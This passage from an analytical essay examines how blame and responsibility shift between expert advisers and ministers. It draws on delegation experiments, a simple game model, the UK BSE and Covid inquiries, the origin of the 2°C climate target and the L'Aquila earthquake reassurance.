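Experts who advise governments have credibility and access to protect. In a passage from *The Fifth Branch* (1990) that Wagner quotes, Sheila Jasanoff observes that sending a sensitive issue to an advisory committee is one of the most politically acceptable options an agency has, even if the agency's motive is to move a political problem into an arena that seems objective. A committee serves this purpose only while it seems objective, so its members have good reason not to say how much risk they would accept.

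Advisers who appear to take sides may lose their seats. Citing Jasanoff, Wagner describes a congressional investigation into an alleged "hit list" from the Reagan administration. The list classified more than 90 scientists by their attitude to regulation, apparently so that officials could choose sympathetic ones for prominent places on the EPA's Science Advisory Board. The investigation did not lead to charges. Still, a scientist who heard about the list would have learned that she could lose a place because of her opinions on acceptable risk.

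Not all experts hold back, though. Wagner cites Ted Greenwood's study of air-pollution limits, which found that the EPA's risk assessment offices, staffed largely by scientists, had taken over a sizeable share of the administrator's discretion. Philip Handler, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, argued openly that most of the public knew too little to judge complicated technical matters. When experts answer the value question themselves, deference runs only one way, and the value judgments are often hard to see. Boundary-work can therefore lead experts to claim a question that brings them authority or to disown one that brings accountability.

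### Does delegation really shift the blame?

Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether this works, using seven versions of a game with 920 students in Zurich.

The students played in groups of four. In the main version, the first player could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first and second players and 1 each for the other two, the receivers. The first player could also delegate the choice to the second, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the receivers could spend a point to take up to seven points away from the other players. A point was worth 3 Swiss francs, then about $2.40. The receivers had to say in advance how they would respond to each possible outcome, so the main version produced answers from 72 of them.

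| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated and the second chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating cut the first player's punishment by more than two thirds. Players seem to have expected this. The share of first players who delegated was 17% (6 of 35) when receivers could not punish and 56% (20 of 36) when they could. In a version with ten rounds, the share rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five. First players who left the choice to a die also lost less when the split was unfair, an average of 2.98 points against 4.64 for those who chose the unfair split themselves.

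Delegation mainly changed whom receivers punished for an unfair split. It had almost no effect on how fair the outcomes were. When receivers could punish, the unfair split occurred in 38% of groups where the first player had to choose and in 39% of groups where the first player could delegate the choice.

Bartling and Fischbacher also compared explanations for the punishment. The best single predictor was how much a player's action raised the probability of the unfair split above what people would have expected beforehand. It explained 42% of the variation, compared with 29% for a measure of the players' intentions and 21% for a measure of how unequal the outcome was. If citizens judge officials in a similar way, everyone involved can let a default stand and attract little blame. For example, when a product is already on sale and people expect it to stay there, a minister's silence does not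 make that outcome more likely.

In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher describe the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. Of these findings, this is the closest to circular deference, because the principal and the agent can each think that the other decided.

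Later studies extend and complicate these results. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* reports that principals can escape blame even by delegating to intermediaries who have no power. This suggests that a minister could shift blame to an advisory panel that has no legal say over the outcome. But in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose whether to delegate, and found that those who kept the decision gave recipients less than agents did. Whether delegation hurts recipients may therefore depend on who chooses to delegate.

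Unlike a ministry, the second player in the Zurich game could neither refuse the decision nor pass it back, so the players could not keep deferring to each other. Somebody always had to choose, so nothing was decided by default. Receivers also knew exactly who had chosen and how much they had lost as a result. People harmed by a technology may never learn either of these things, or may learn them only years later.

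Ministers also have a good reason to delegate, since experts know more than they do, but the experimenters deliberately removed that reason. Ministers also work with the same advisers for years, watched by a parliament and the press. The experiments show that delegating a decision can shift the blame for it, and that people take advantage of this. They cannot show how often ministers consult experts to avoid blame.

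### A model of the deadlock

Two sides that both want a decision can still fail to reach one, as a small model with invented numbers shows. The institute can state its finding, including the value choices built into it, and the minister can state how much risk she accepts. Each side that speaks loses 3 points for the effort and exposure to criticism. If both speak, they get a decision that somebody answers for, and each gains 10 points. If only one speaks, there is no such decision, and the speaker still loses 3 points.

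| | Minister speaks | Minister stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Institute speaks | Institute 7, minister 7 | Institute −3, minister 0 |
| Institute stays silent | Institute 0, minister −3 | Institute 0, minister 0 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If both speak, a side that falls silent drops from 7 to 0, and if both are silent, a side that speaks up drops from 0 to −3. Silence can therefore last indefinitely, even though both sides would prefer that both speak.

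If neither can see what the other is doing, each has to guess. Let p be the probability that the other side speaks. The expected value of speaking is

7p − 3(1 − p) = 10p − 3,

and the value of silence is 0, so speaking is worthwhile only if p is greater than 0.3. A director who thinks the minister has one chance in four of responding will say nothing. Her silence then gives the minister grounds for the same pessimism.

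The deadlock ends if one side visibly moves first. If the director publishes her finding before the minister has to act, the minister gets 7 by answering and 0 by staying silent, so she answers. The director can foresee this, so she has reason to publish first. The minister could instead go first by announcing, before the tests begin, how much risk she will accept. In either case, the first statement has to leave the other side a question to answer, which a bare "no concern" from the director would not do.

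The first move fails if the minister expects too much blame. Suppose that blame for ruling on the model lowers her payoff by b, so that answering the director is worth 7 − b to her. If b is 5, she still answers. If b is 8, she would lose 1 by answering, so she stays silent even though the director has spoken. A director who expects this will not speak either, because she would lose 3. If the director is unsure how much the minister fears blame, she should go first only if she thinks the chance of an answer is above 0.3.

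Silence has carried no penalty so far. If the minister faces a penalty s for staying silent, she will answer as long as b is less than 7 + s. When b is 8, any penalty above 1 is enough to make her answer. This is the reasoning behind rules that force one side to move first or the other to reply.

The model also assumes that both sides want a decision, but sometimes one of them prefers the default. The EPA's leaders in 1982 may have preferred it, if critics were right that they had already decided not to regulate formaldehyde when they reviewed the science. An official who prefers the default gains nothing from a clear finding and has no reason to act on one, even if she is confident that the experts will provide it. She will respond only if staying silent would be worse for her than ruling.

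## Who decided on BSE and Covid in Britain, scientists or ministers?

The three-part test requires evidence from both the experts and the officials, and most decisions leave little of it. Two British exceptions are the government's handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", in the 1980s and 1990s, and its handling of Covid-19. In both cases ministers told the public that they were relying on scientific advice. Public inquiries into both later questioned the scientists and ministers and read what they had written in private.

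### BSE and the "remote" risk

BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy) is a fatal brain disease of cattle. British government vets identified it in 1986, and it spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. For years ministers told the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 they announced that people had probably caught a new and fatal disease, variant CJD, from BSE. A later government asked Lord Phillips, a senior judge, to review the response up to that date. The BSE Inquiry (2000), usually known as the Phillips Inquiry, had to take account of what was known at the time.

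In 1988 nobody knew whether people could catch BSE. Ministers appointed a working party of four scientists under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. It reported in February 1989 that the risk to humans was remote, and added that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong.

Both parts of that statement matter to a decision, because even a remote risk can justify precautions if the possible harm is large enough. How much precaution to take was therefore partly a question of values.

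Officials lost sight of the working party's warning. The BSE Inquiry found that for years the government cited the working party as if it had shown scientifically that the risk was remote, when it had given a provisional opinion based on thin evidence.

In February 1988, agriculture officials proposed that the government slaughter visibly sick cattle and destroy the carcasses. Ministers waited for Southwood's working party, and the policy took effect only in August, after the group had recommended it. The inquiry concluded that the government sometimes sought outside advice on decisions it could have made faster and better on its own.

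Ministers did not always defer to their experts, though. In November 1989 they banned brain, spinal cord and some other cattle offal from all human food, although the working party had recommended keeping such material out of baby food only. Ministers were accountable for choosing the stricter rule.

On the wider question of whether beef was safe, the deference was one-sided. The working party gave its view without waiting for ministers to say how much risk was acceptable, and ministers treated that view as settling the matter. The inquiry did not think ministers had lied, because they believed the risk was remote and were anxious to prevent a panic. In a Commons debate on the inquiry's report (Hansard, 2001), one speaker complained that the government "did not trust the public to understand complex issues of risk and uncertainty". The speaker also quoted Phillips, who had described the object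 of the government's publicity as "sedation".

### The spinal cord

The reassurance also meant that few of the people enforcing the rules thought human lives were at stake. This mattered most in slaughterhouses, where the 1989 ban required workers to remove the spinal cord, one of the most infectious parts of a cow with BSE. Any pieces they left behind could get into food, especially through mechanically recovered meat, a paste that machines strip from the bones under pressure.

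By then the government had a standing committee of outside scientists, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), to advise it on BSE. Officials asked SEAC for policy advice on almost every decision about the disease, and in 1990 they asked it about the risk from slaughterhouse practices.

SEAC saw no need for action because its members believed that workers were removing the spinal cord cleanly, leaving nothing dangerous on the carcass. Some officials knew that the carcasses were not clean. They could have told SEAC that it was mistaken, but they took its answer to mean that the contamination did not matter.

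Contaminated carcasses therefore continued to enter the food supply, and neither the committee nor the ministry had decided that this was acceptable. In 1995 inspectors found spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit for food. SEAC then advised the government to stop the recovery of meat from cattle backbones, and ministers banned it that December.

This is the closest of the British cases to circular deference. It meets the first condition of the test, because the decision depended on both how much spinal cord remained and how much was tolerable. It also meets the third, because the outcome was a default decision. The second condition is harder to judge. Officials followed SEAC on whether the contamination mattered, while SEAC relied on the ministry to enforce the ban. But SEAC never said it was leaving the decision to officials. It gave an answer that rested on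 a false premise. On a strict reading, the case fails the test, though the result was the same as if each side had openly deferred to the other.

The inquiry concluded that ministers should not normally ask an advisory committee which policy to adopt if the decision means balancing considerations outside the committee's expertise. They can ask it to set out the options and their consequences. SEAC's members understood the disease, but they had no special knowledge of how abattoirs worked, what stricter enforcement would cost or how much risk shoppers would accept. The inquiry also said departments should keep enough scientists on their own staff to understand and question the advice they received.

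*The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, a comment in a medical journal, was harsher. It accused the government of wrongly pushing its expert committees into the "policy-making limelight" and of "manipulating" SEAC. But the spinal-cord episode can be explained without manipulation, by a committee that did not ask about conditions in slaughterhouses and officials who did not volunteer what they knew.

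### What ministers asked SAGE

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) assembles experts for a particular crisis. It first met about Covid on 22 January 2020. By February 2022 it had met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists had contributed to its work. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Sir Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England.

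On paper, SAGE's remit avoided the problem Phillips had found with SEAC. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Baroness Hallett (2025), the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, writes that SAGE advises only on scientific matters and does not formulate policy. It gives ministers a consensus view of the evidence, and they decide what to do.

SAGE's usefulness depended on what ministers and officials asked, and they often asked poor questions. Vallance told the inquiry that the government's questions were too detailed for the evidence available. Officials overwhelmed SAGE's modelling group, SPI-M-O, with requests to simulate very specific policies. The scientists who led its behavioural group described other requests as vague or poorly formulated, and having to clarify them delayed the answers. Departments also bypassed SAGE and sent requests directly to its sub-groups. Catherine Noakes,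 who chaired the group on how the virus spread in buildings and other environments, recalled "almost impossible timescales".

A more serious problem was that the scientists did not always know what ministers were trying to achieve. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said that his group had been slow to examine lockdowns in detail and should have spent more time on them in early March 2020. It had not done so because it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Hallett reached a similar conclusion about the advisory groups generally. Ministers had not stated their objectives or "red lines", so the scientists modelled a cautious range of measures.

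Edmunds's account suggests a deadlock like the one between the director and the minister in the invented case. Modellers were unsure what ministers would accept and gave less attention to the most drastic option. Ministers then received advice in which that option was less developed than the others, and could easily have mistaken this for a scientific judgement. Scientists who leave out a policy because politicians might refuse it are making a political judgement that may go unnoticed.

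The scientists also learned little about what became of their work. All contact with decision-makers went through Vallance and Whitty, who, according to Edmunds, were scrupulous about not reporting private government discussions back to SAGE. This protected the advice from political influence. But James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, said that its advice often seemed to disappear "into a black hole". His co-chair, Lucy Yardley, said that working out which decisions the advice had affected, and why, was almost entirely guesswork.

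The process improved during 2020. In the summer, officials set up a system to screen and track requests. In December, after two national lockdowns in England, the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce began attending meetings of SAGE and the modelling group. This gave the scientists a better idea of which policies were conceivable.

### "Following the science"

The UK government held 30 press conferences about Covid between 17 March and 17 April 2020, and at 15 of them a speaker used some version of the phrase "following the science". Hallett found that the phrase blurred the line between advice and policy and obscured ministers' accountability, because it implied that scientists had dictated what the government did. Alex Thomas, the inquiry's expert witness on political decision-making, thought ministers had used it as a "shield" to hide their part in unpalatable decisions.

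The public could not check the claim at the time. The government published a first set of SAGE papers on 20 March 2020. On 4 May it published the names of participants who agreed to be identified, and it released the minutes only on 29 May. All 30 press conferences therefore took place before anyone outside government could read what SAGE had concluded at its meetings. Some scientists objected strongly enough to set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, under Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser.

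Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told the inquiry that he saw the limits of the "mantra" as early as 28 February, after a conversation with Whitty. He said he understood then that many of the decisions would be moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could settle, but his government went on using the phrase for weeks.

Not everyone thought the phrase did harm. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said it had not put too much responsibility on scientists, because politicians considered the advice and then decided. Jason Leitch, the Scottish Government's national clinical director, defended it as simply true. Other leaders were more cautious. Mark Drakeford, the first minister of Wales, said he preferred "informed by". Nicola Sturgeon, the first minister of Scotland, told the public in April 2020 that the science would never be exact and that her government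 would also have to make careful judgements.

The scientists gave a consistent account of their role, which Vallance summed up as "science advisers advise and ministers decide". He thought the phrase "following the science" had merged the advice with the policy, and that some people had wanted to "hide behind" the science. Whitty called the idea that the government was following the science a misunderstanding, because economic, social, political and operational issues had also, rightly, informed its decisions. Dame Angela McLean, who later succeeded Vallance, blamed the misunderstanding partly on the press conferences, where scientific advisers stood beside ministers but nobody represented the other kinds of evidence.

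Their account describes the remit fairly, but it leaves out how much advisers influenced the choices that ministers saw. SAGE's minutes recorded a consensus and left out minority views. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in the modelling group, told the inquiry that a single view gives policymakers too few options and steers their decisions.

Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice. He argued that a prime minister given several conflicting opinions would have asked the advisers which one to listen to, and would then have decided on the basis of one person's view. This is a practical objection to Betz's proposal that scientists should report the whole range of possibilities and leave the choice to politicians. A range helps only a politician who knows how to use it, and some struggled. Vallance wrote in his notes in June 2020 that Johnson found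 the difference between relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand".

Hallett judged that the consensus approach had worked on balance. It caused an estimated delay of two days at most. But she wanted future minutes to record how confident the group was and explain its uncertainties. Some of SAGE's minutes had done this with confidence ratings, and Whitty agreed that it should have been routine from the beginning. Hallett also wanted advisers to offer a range of options, as Phillips had recommended 25 years earlier.

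### The first lockdown

Johnson announced the first national lockdown on 23 March 2020. The House of Commons health and science committees examined the timing in a joint report in October 2021, *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*. They called the early decisions one of the worst public health failures in British history. They also found that the slow, gradual approach of the first weeks was a deliberate policy that official scientific advisers had proposed and all four UK governments had adopted, not the result of ministers overruling their advisers.

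The committees thought ministers should have questioned their advisers' recommendations more before following them. If the committees were right, the late lockdown was mainly a case of one-sided deference, by ministers to advisers. Whether to lock down was as much a question of values as of fact, since a lockdown takes schooling, income and liberty from some people to save the lives of others.

Edmunds's evidence complicates this finding, because he recalled that the modellers had been guessing what ministers would accept. To that extent each side deferred to the other, and the second condition of the test is nearly met. But this is one participant's recollection, and it concerns how much work a group did on lockdowns, not a refusal to advise on them.

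The case does not meet the third condition in any event. Ministers adopted a policy, so the outcome was not a default, and a prime minister has to answer to Parliament for such decisions. In March 2020 MPs could not compare the prime minister's decisions with the minutes of his advisers' meetings, which weakened that accountability but did not remove it.

### Who weighed the costs

SAGE's remit did not cover the economic effects of the virus or of lockdowns. Hallett found that the UK government had set up no equivalent of SAGE for economics. It relied mainly on the Treasury, the finance ministry, to estimate these effects.

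The Treasury had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, said her staff had modelled individual measures, such as the effect of closing schools on parents' ability to work. They had not estimated the loss of jobs or economic activity from any lockdown, or from not locking down. The Treasury thought this was impossible, partly because nobody could predict how people would behave as infections rose. It had not consulted SAGE's behavioural scientists, who might have helped with that.

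Lombardelli had reason to be uncertain. People stay at home during an epidemic even if no law requires it, so the economy suffers with or without a lockdown, and it is hard to separate the lockdown's effect from the epidemic's. But ministers had to make the comparison, and an economist could have given them a range. Other witnesses told the inquiry that a single model combining the economy and the epidemic was possible, and Hallett agreed that the government should try to build one.

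Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they believed the Treasury already had the expertise. Hallett called that confidence misplaced. In October Johnson wrote in a note on strategy, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis".

Economic concerns were a significant factor when the government eased restrictions in England in the summer of 2020. The government was by then publishing SAGE's advice, but it did not publish the economic advice it received. Anyone who read the published record would have thought that ministers received only scientific advice.

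Scotland went further in considering the different kinds of harm together, adopting a "four harms" framework in April 2020 that covered direct harm from Covid, other harm to health, and harm to society and the economy. Even so, Hallett found little evidence of substantial economic modelling in any of the four nations. Ministers can use such a framework to identify the harms they have to weigh, but not to estimate how large each one is.

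### The lockdown that ministers refused

By September 2020 infections were rising again. On 21 September SAGE listed a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", among the measures ministers should consider introducing immediately. The day before, Johnson had sought other opinions at a meeting with scientists who dissented from the mainstream view and with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist.

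The Treasury opposed the circuit breaker. A paper prepared for the chancellor, the finance minister, called it "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly" at a cabinet committee. The paper described the economic damage only in general terms and did not consider how the economy would fare without a circuit breaker. Ministers chose milder restrictions, then announced a second national lockdown at the end of October.

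This decision was neither circular nor one-sided deference. Scientists proposed a measure, the prime minister heard other views, and his government rejected it. The minutes of the SAGE meeting became public on 12 October, and within days the leader of the opposition asked Johnson in Parliament why he had not followed SAGE's advice. The division of labour was sound in form, though half of the analysis was missing. "Following the science" could not have been an accurate description of how this government made decisions, because within six months it had both adopted and rejected the same committee's advice.

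When ministers did impose the second lockdown, they again turned to the scientists to back them publicly. They justified it partly with "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. Whitty said the advisers had not meant these as predictions, but that people often took them that way. When things turned out less badly, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for getting it wrong. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London said critics portrayed the modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

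Two men accosted and assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Strangers threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family. Hallett thought the phrase "following the science" might have contributed to the abuse. She could not show that it had, and people angry about lockdowns may have attacked well-known scientists whatever ministers said. But the abuse fits the Zurich experiment on delegation, in which players punished whoever appeared to have made the choice. Abuse also gives experts a reason to say less next time. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish Government and received death threats, said she did not know whether she would serve on such a group again.

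### An adviser with two hats

Northern Ireland differed in that its chief medical officer, Sir Michael McBride, both advised ministers and was responsible for public health policy within the Department of Health. During the pandemic he also took on operational work. He told the inquiry that it almost seemed as if he was "trying to wear two hats". He maintained that his professional advice was independent, but Hallett found it hard to see how he could have kept the roles apart.

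Most of the scientific advice reached the Northern Ireland Executive, the power-sharing government, through McBride's department. Ministers outside the department did not receive the minutes of the local scientific group or a summary of SAGE's papers. Arlene Foster, the first minister, thought the department might have been reluctant to show ministers the raw material. Hallett found no evidence that the politicians had asked for it. Foster described following the science as "something of a comfort blanket" for society.

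The deference here was one-sided and unusually complete. The ministers who were supposed to decide together relied for medical advice on one department, which also led the response. The second condition of the test is not met, because McBride and his colleagues were not waiting for the rest of the Executive and, according to Hallett, at times regarded it as an obstacle.

Her first recommendation was to make the chief medical officer an independent adviser with no managerial duties in the department. This would make it clearer who was advising and who was deciding, but it would not by itself make ministers read the evidence.

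### What has changed since

Most of Hallett's other formal recommendations on scientific advice deal with who gives it and who can read it. She wanted Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to have representatives at SAGE from the start of an emergency. She also wanted the government to keep a register of willing experts and refresh it through open calls for applications. She recommended that governments routinely publish their scientific, economic and social advice, along with the minutes of expert groups, unless there was a good reason not to, such as commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security or legal privilege.

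The UK Government (2026) replied in March 2026 that it broadly agreed with her recommendations. It had already changed its guidance so that the chief scientific advisers of the three devolved governments could observe SAGE from the start. It also had a register of experts, but it treated open calls as a longer-term aim because of the work of assessing applicants.

In its published response, the government promised less than she had asked for. It pointed to guidance from 2024, under which SAGE's papers and minutes will come out "as and when appropriate", and said officials would try to publish them as soon as practicable. It did not commit to publishing economic advice routinely, and promised only to keep its guidance on technical advice under review. Much of the response was about informing the public how to prepare for emergencies, which is useful but would not help anyone judge a minister's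 decision.

Neither document would require ministers to explain how they had used the advice. Hallett urged governments to explain more fully the factors behind their decisions, but she did not make this a formal recommendation in her chapter on scientific advice. A duty to respond would go further. Without one, publication of the advice is the main way for outsiders to find out whether ministers followed it. The UK Government reserved the right to withhold advice after weighing the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion. Hallett's examples did not include public opinion, and this factor could allow a minister to keep advice private because it would be unpopular.

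## Who decided how much warming is dangerous, and who told L'Aquila it was safe?

In Britain everyone at least knew which ministers had the power to decide, but nobody has that power over the temperature of the planet. In 1992 states agreed on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Article 2 of the *Full Text of the Convention* sets out their aim of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The states did not specify that level, only that they should reach it in time for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to stay secure and for economies to develop sustainably.

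Deciding whether warming is dangerous involves both a factual question, such as how much it would cut harvests, and a value question, such as how large a cut counts as dangerous. The IPCC, which later international scientific reports on AI took as a model, leaves the value question to governments, as it said in its 2001 assessment. Chris Field, an IPCC scientist, told negotiators in 2013 that judging what is dangerous goes beyond the methods of science, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015). Somebody has to choose which impacts to avoid, in what kind of future world, with what probability and for whom.

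The IPCC's summaries for policymakers contain no recommendations for action, as the German research institute SWP (2023) explains. But governments debate and approve every sentence, so they cannot easily disown the findings later.

### Where the 2°C limit came from

*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the 2°C limit to the economist William Nordhaus. In papers from 1975 and 1977, he suggested keeping the climate within its normal long-term range. He thought that warming of 2 or 3°C above the temperature at the time would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. He cited no data for this and called his method of setting a standard "deeply unsatisfactory". By 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion. His later work weighed the costs of cutting emissions against the damage avoided, and favoured letting the temperature rise by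 about 3.5°C by around 2200.

The 2°C figure reappeared in 1990 with a different justification. An international advisory group on greenhouse gases argued that the risks of grave damage to ecosystems and of abrupt changes would grow rapidly beyond 2°C. The IPCC's first assessment, published the same year, did not discuss a 2°C limit.

The German Advisory Council on Global Change, a group of scientists that advises the German government, set out its reasoning in 1995 in enough detail for a reader to check it. The council estimated that the highest global average temperature of roughly the past 800,000 years was 16.1°C. It allowed a further 0.5°C as a tolerance, which gave a ceiling of 16.6°C. The average in 1995 was 15.3°C, so 1.3°C remained. The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C since pre-industrial times, which brings the total to 2°C:

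16.1 + 0.5 − 15.3 + 0.7 = 2.0.

Three of these figures are estimates of past or present temperatures, but the 0.5°C tolerance is a choice. With no tolerance the limit would have been 1.5°C, and with a tolerance of 1°C it would have been 2.5°C. How far people should go beyond past conditions is partly a question of values, and the council's answer is easy to miss among the measurements.

The calculation reflected the thinking of Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a physicist who later chaired the council. He convinced Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, and the Jaegers credit this with starting the political process that made the limit famous. The Council of the European Union adopted the limit in 1996.

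### "The scientific view"

The EU's ministers presented the limit in 1996 as something they believed. Later official texts gave the credit to science.

| Year | Who | How they justified the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | EU Council | It "believes" that warming should not exceed 2°C, given the serious risk |
| 2009 | G8 leaders, and the Copenhagen Accord | They recognise "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C |
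| 2010 | UN conference in Cancún | Deep cuts in emissions are "required according to science" to hold warming below 2°C |

The Copenhagen Accord was not binding. After 13 hours of debate, delegates agreed only to "take note" of it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015). A year later, the conference in Cancún formally adopted the limit.

The attribution had changed by 2005, when an EU policy document said that ministers had based their 1996 decision on the IPCC's second assessment and that the benefits of a 2°C limit outweighed the costs. Jaeger and Jaeger found that the IPCC figures in the document, taken at face value, would justify a limit of 1°C or even 0.5°C. If one gives less weight to costs and benefits in the distant future, as economists usually do, Nordhaus's much higher figure becomes plausible again. Either way, the figures hardly supported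 2°C. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) point out in *2°C* that the IPCC cites the limit as a proposal of the European Union, so a reader trying to find out who chose it would have been referred from the EU to the IPCC and back to the EU.

*History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces the limit to rules of thumb that scientists and economists had developed since the 1970s to guide research and policy. *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2015) states that no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target, and that 2°C was a political consensus about what seemed achievable and tolerable.

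That is true of the IPCC, whose mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, but not of scientists in general. The German council consisted of scientists, and it recommended a limit. But a recommendation from one country's advisers is not a "scientific view" that the whole world can simply recognise.

Knutti and colleagues also criticise their own profession for being "remarkably silent" on defending specific targets. One reason they give is that climate policy discussions often turn into ideological fights in which opponents try to discredit scientists. Their co-author Joeri Rogelj returned the question to policymakers in a 2015 press release from his institute, IIASA, saying they now had to "consider what can be considered safe".

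Others see cooperation in the same history. *Anchor Management*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the limit as the product of a mutually beneficial dialogue between climate scientists and policy advisers, and Cointe and colleagues think the two groups made it together. This is probably the better account of how the limit arose, but it doesn't establish who should defend it when somebody asks why it isn't 1.5°C.

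The Jaegers think no such defence is necessary. They compare the warming limit to a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Nobody can prove that 50 is better than 47, but a round number that everyone knows lets people coordinate, and they can revise it with experience. Game theorists call such a number a focal point. The comparison explains why an arbitrary number can be useful, but the warming limit had no known authority that people could ask for a lower one, as drivers can with a speed limit.

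### Two years of questions

Governments also agreed in Cancún to review their goal between 2013 and 2015 and to consider a stricter one of 1.5°C. To inform the review, they set up a "structured expert dialogue", in which negotiators questioned scientists face to face. It met in four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015. More than 70 experts took part, including 30 from the IPCC. Governments asked about 260 questions and received over 330 answers.

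The negotiators asked which levels of impact would be safe. The experts replied that calling a level "safe" or "dangerous" implies a value judgement. They said that even the 0.85°C of warming that had already occurred might be unsafe for a village already facing severe impacts.

The experts then compared the options, which kept the exchange from becoming another case of circular deference. At 1.5°C, up to half of the world's coral reefs might survive, sea-level rise might stay below a metre, and most species could move fast enough to keep up with the changing climate. Reaching that goal would require faster and more expensive emissions cuts. It would also rely more heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which could harm food supplies and biodiversity. The temperature would probably exceed 1.5°C for a time before coming back down. Negotiators could compare these consequences without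 scientists telling them which to prefer.

Zou Ji of China and Andreas Fischlin of Switzerland, who ran the dialogue and wrote its final report, did express a preference. They advised governments to treat 2°C as a "defence line", not as a "guardrail" up to which everyone would be safe, and to push that line as low as possible. They admitted that the science on 1.5°C was less robust. Fischlin (2016) restates the report's ten main messages. Governments had appointed the two to run the review, and they could give advice that the IPCC could not.

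Governments could still have ignored them. In June 2015 Saudi Arabia and others blocked an agreement to pass the dialogue's conclusions to the negotiators of the new treaty, according to *Remember the Science* (2015), by the campaign group Climate Action Network.

Governments made the decision at the Paris conference that December. The conference's president put forward a draft, the UNFCCC's *The 2013−2015 review* (2015), on 12 December, and the governments adopted it the next day. In the final text, they "take note" of the dialogue and "decide" that the goal is to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They give the significant reduction in risks and impacts as the reason, and no longer claim that science requires the number.

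Governments adopted the 1.5°C goal in 2015 despite uncertainty about it, and also asked scientists to do more research on it. The IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C in 2018.

The dialogue's contribution is hard to judge. More than 100 countries already supported 1.5°C before the Paris conference, including small island states threatened by rising seas. The dialogue gave these countries evidence and made it harder to maintain that 2°C was safe, but they might have won the same wording without it.

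### How the climate case fares in the test

By the end of 2009 the climate case met the first two conditions of the test, because the decision needed answers to both questions, governments were on record as following a scientific view, and the IPCC was on record as leaving the judgement to governments. It also met the third. Until Cancún, states had no agreed definition of the danger they had promised to prevent, and warming continued by default. They then agreed on a number, but nobody had to explain why they chose it. This is a clearer case of circular deference than BSE or Covid.

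This circular deference does not explain why emissions kept rising, though. Governments disagreed about who should make the cuts and who should pay for them, and they would have done so even if one of them had taken responsibility for the number.

The second condition changed in 2015 because governments took the decision in their own name. Three features of the review made that easier. It had a date, so nobody could wait indefinitely for better science. The scientists described what each answer to the value question would involve, instead of simply declining to answer it. And their findings went to a conference that had the power to choose. In the deadlock between the director and the minister, the equivalent is for one side to visibly move first and leave the other a question it can answer.

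Governments still don't have to answer to each other for missing the global goal, although some countries hold themselves more accountable at home, as the UK does through its Climate Change Committee. In 2015, Knutti and colleagues estimated that the world was heading for 3 to 5°C of warming by 2100.

### The meeting in L'Aquila

When the G8 leaders recognised "the scientific view" in July 2009, they were meeting in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy that an earthquake had wrecked three months earlier. An official there had also told the public what scientists thought.

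Small tremors had shaken the area for months. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming people with predictions based on radon gas, a method seismologists did not accept. On 31 March 2009, the day after a shock of about magnitude 4, the national Civil Protection Department brought experts from Italy's Major Risks Commission, its scientific advisory body, to L'Aquila for a meeting that lasted about an hour. In a phone call that investigators had tapped, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had already described the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public.

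According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, the head of the national geophysics institute, said that a major earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but that he could not rule it out.

Residents heard a different message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy. In a television interview recorded before the experts met, he said that according to the scientific community there was no danger, because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine, he agreed. His claim about the tremors was wrong, because small tremors release too little energy to prevent a large earthquake, and a cluster of them slightly raises the chance of one.

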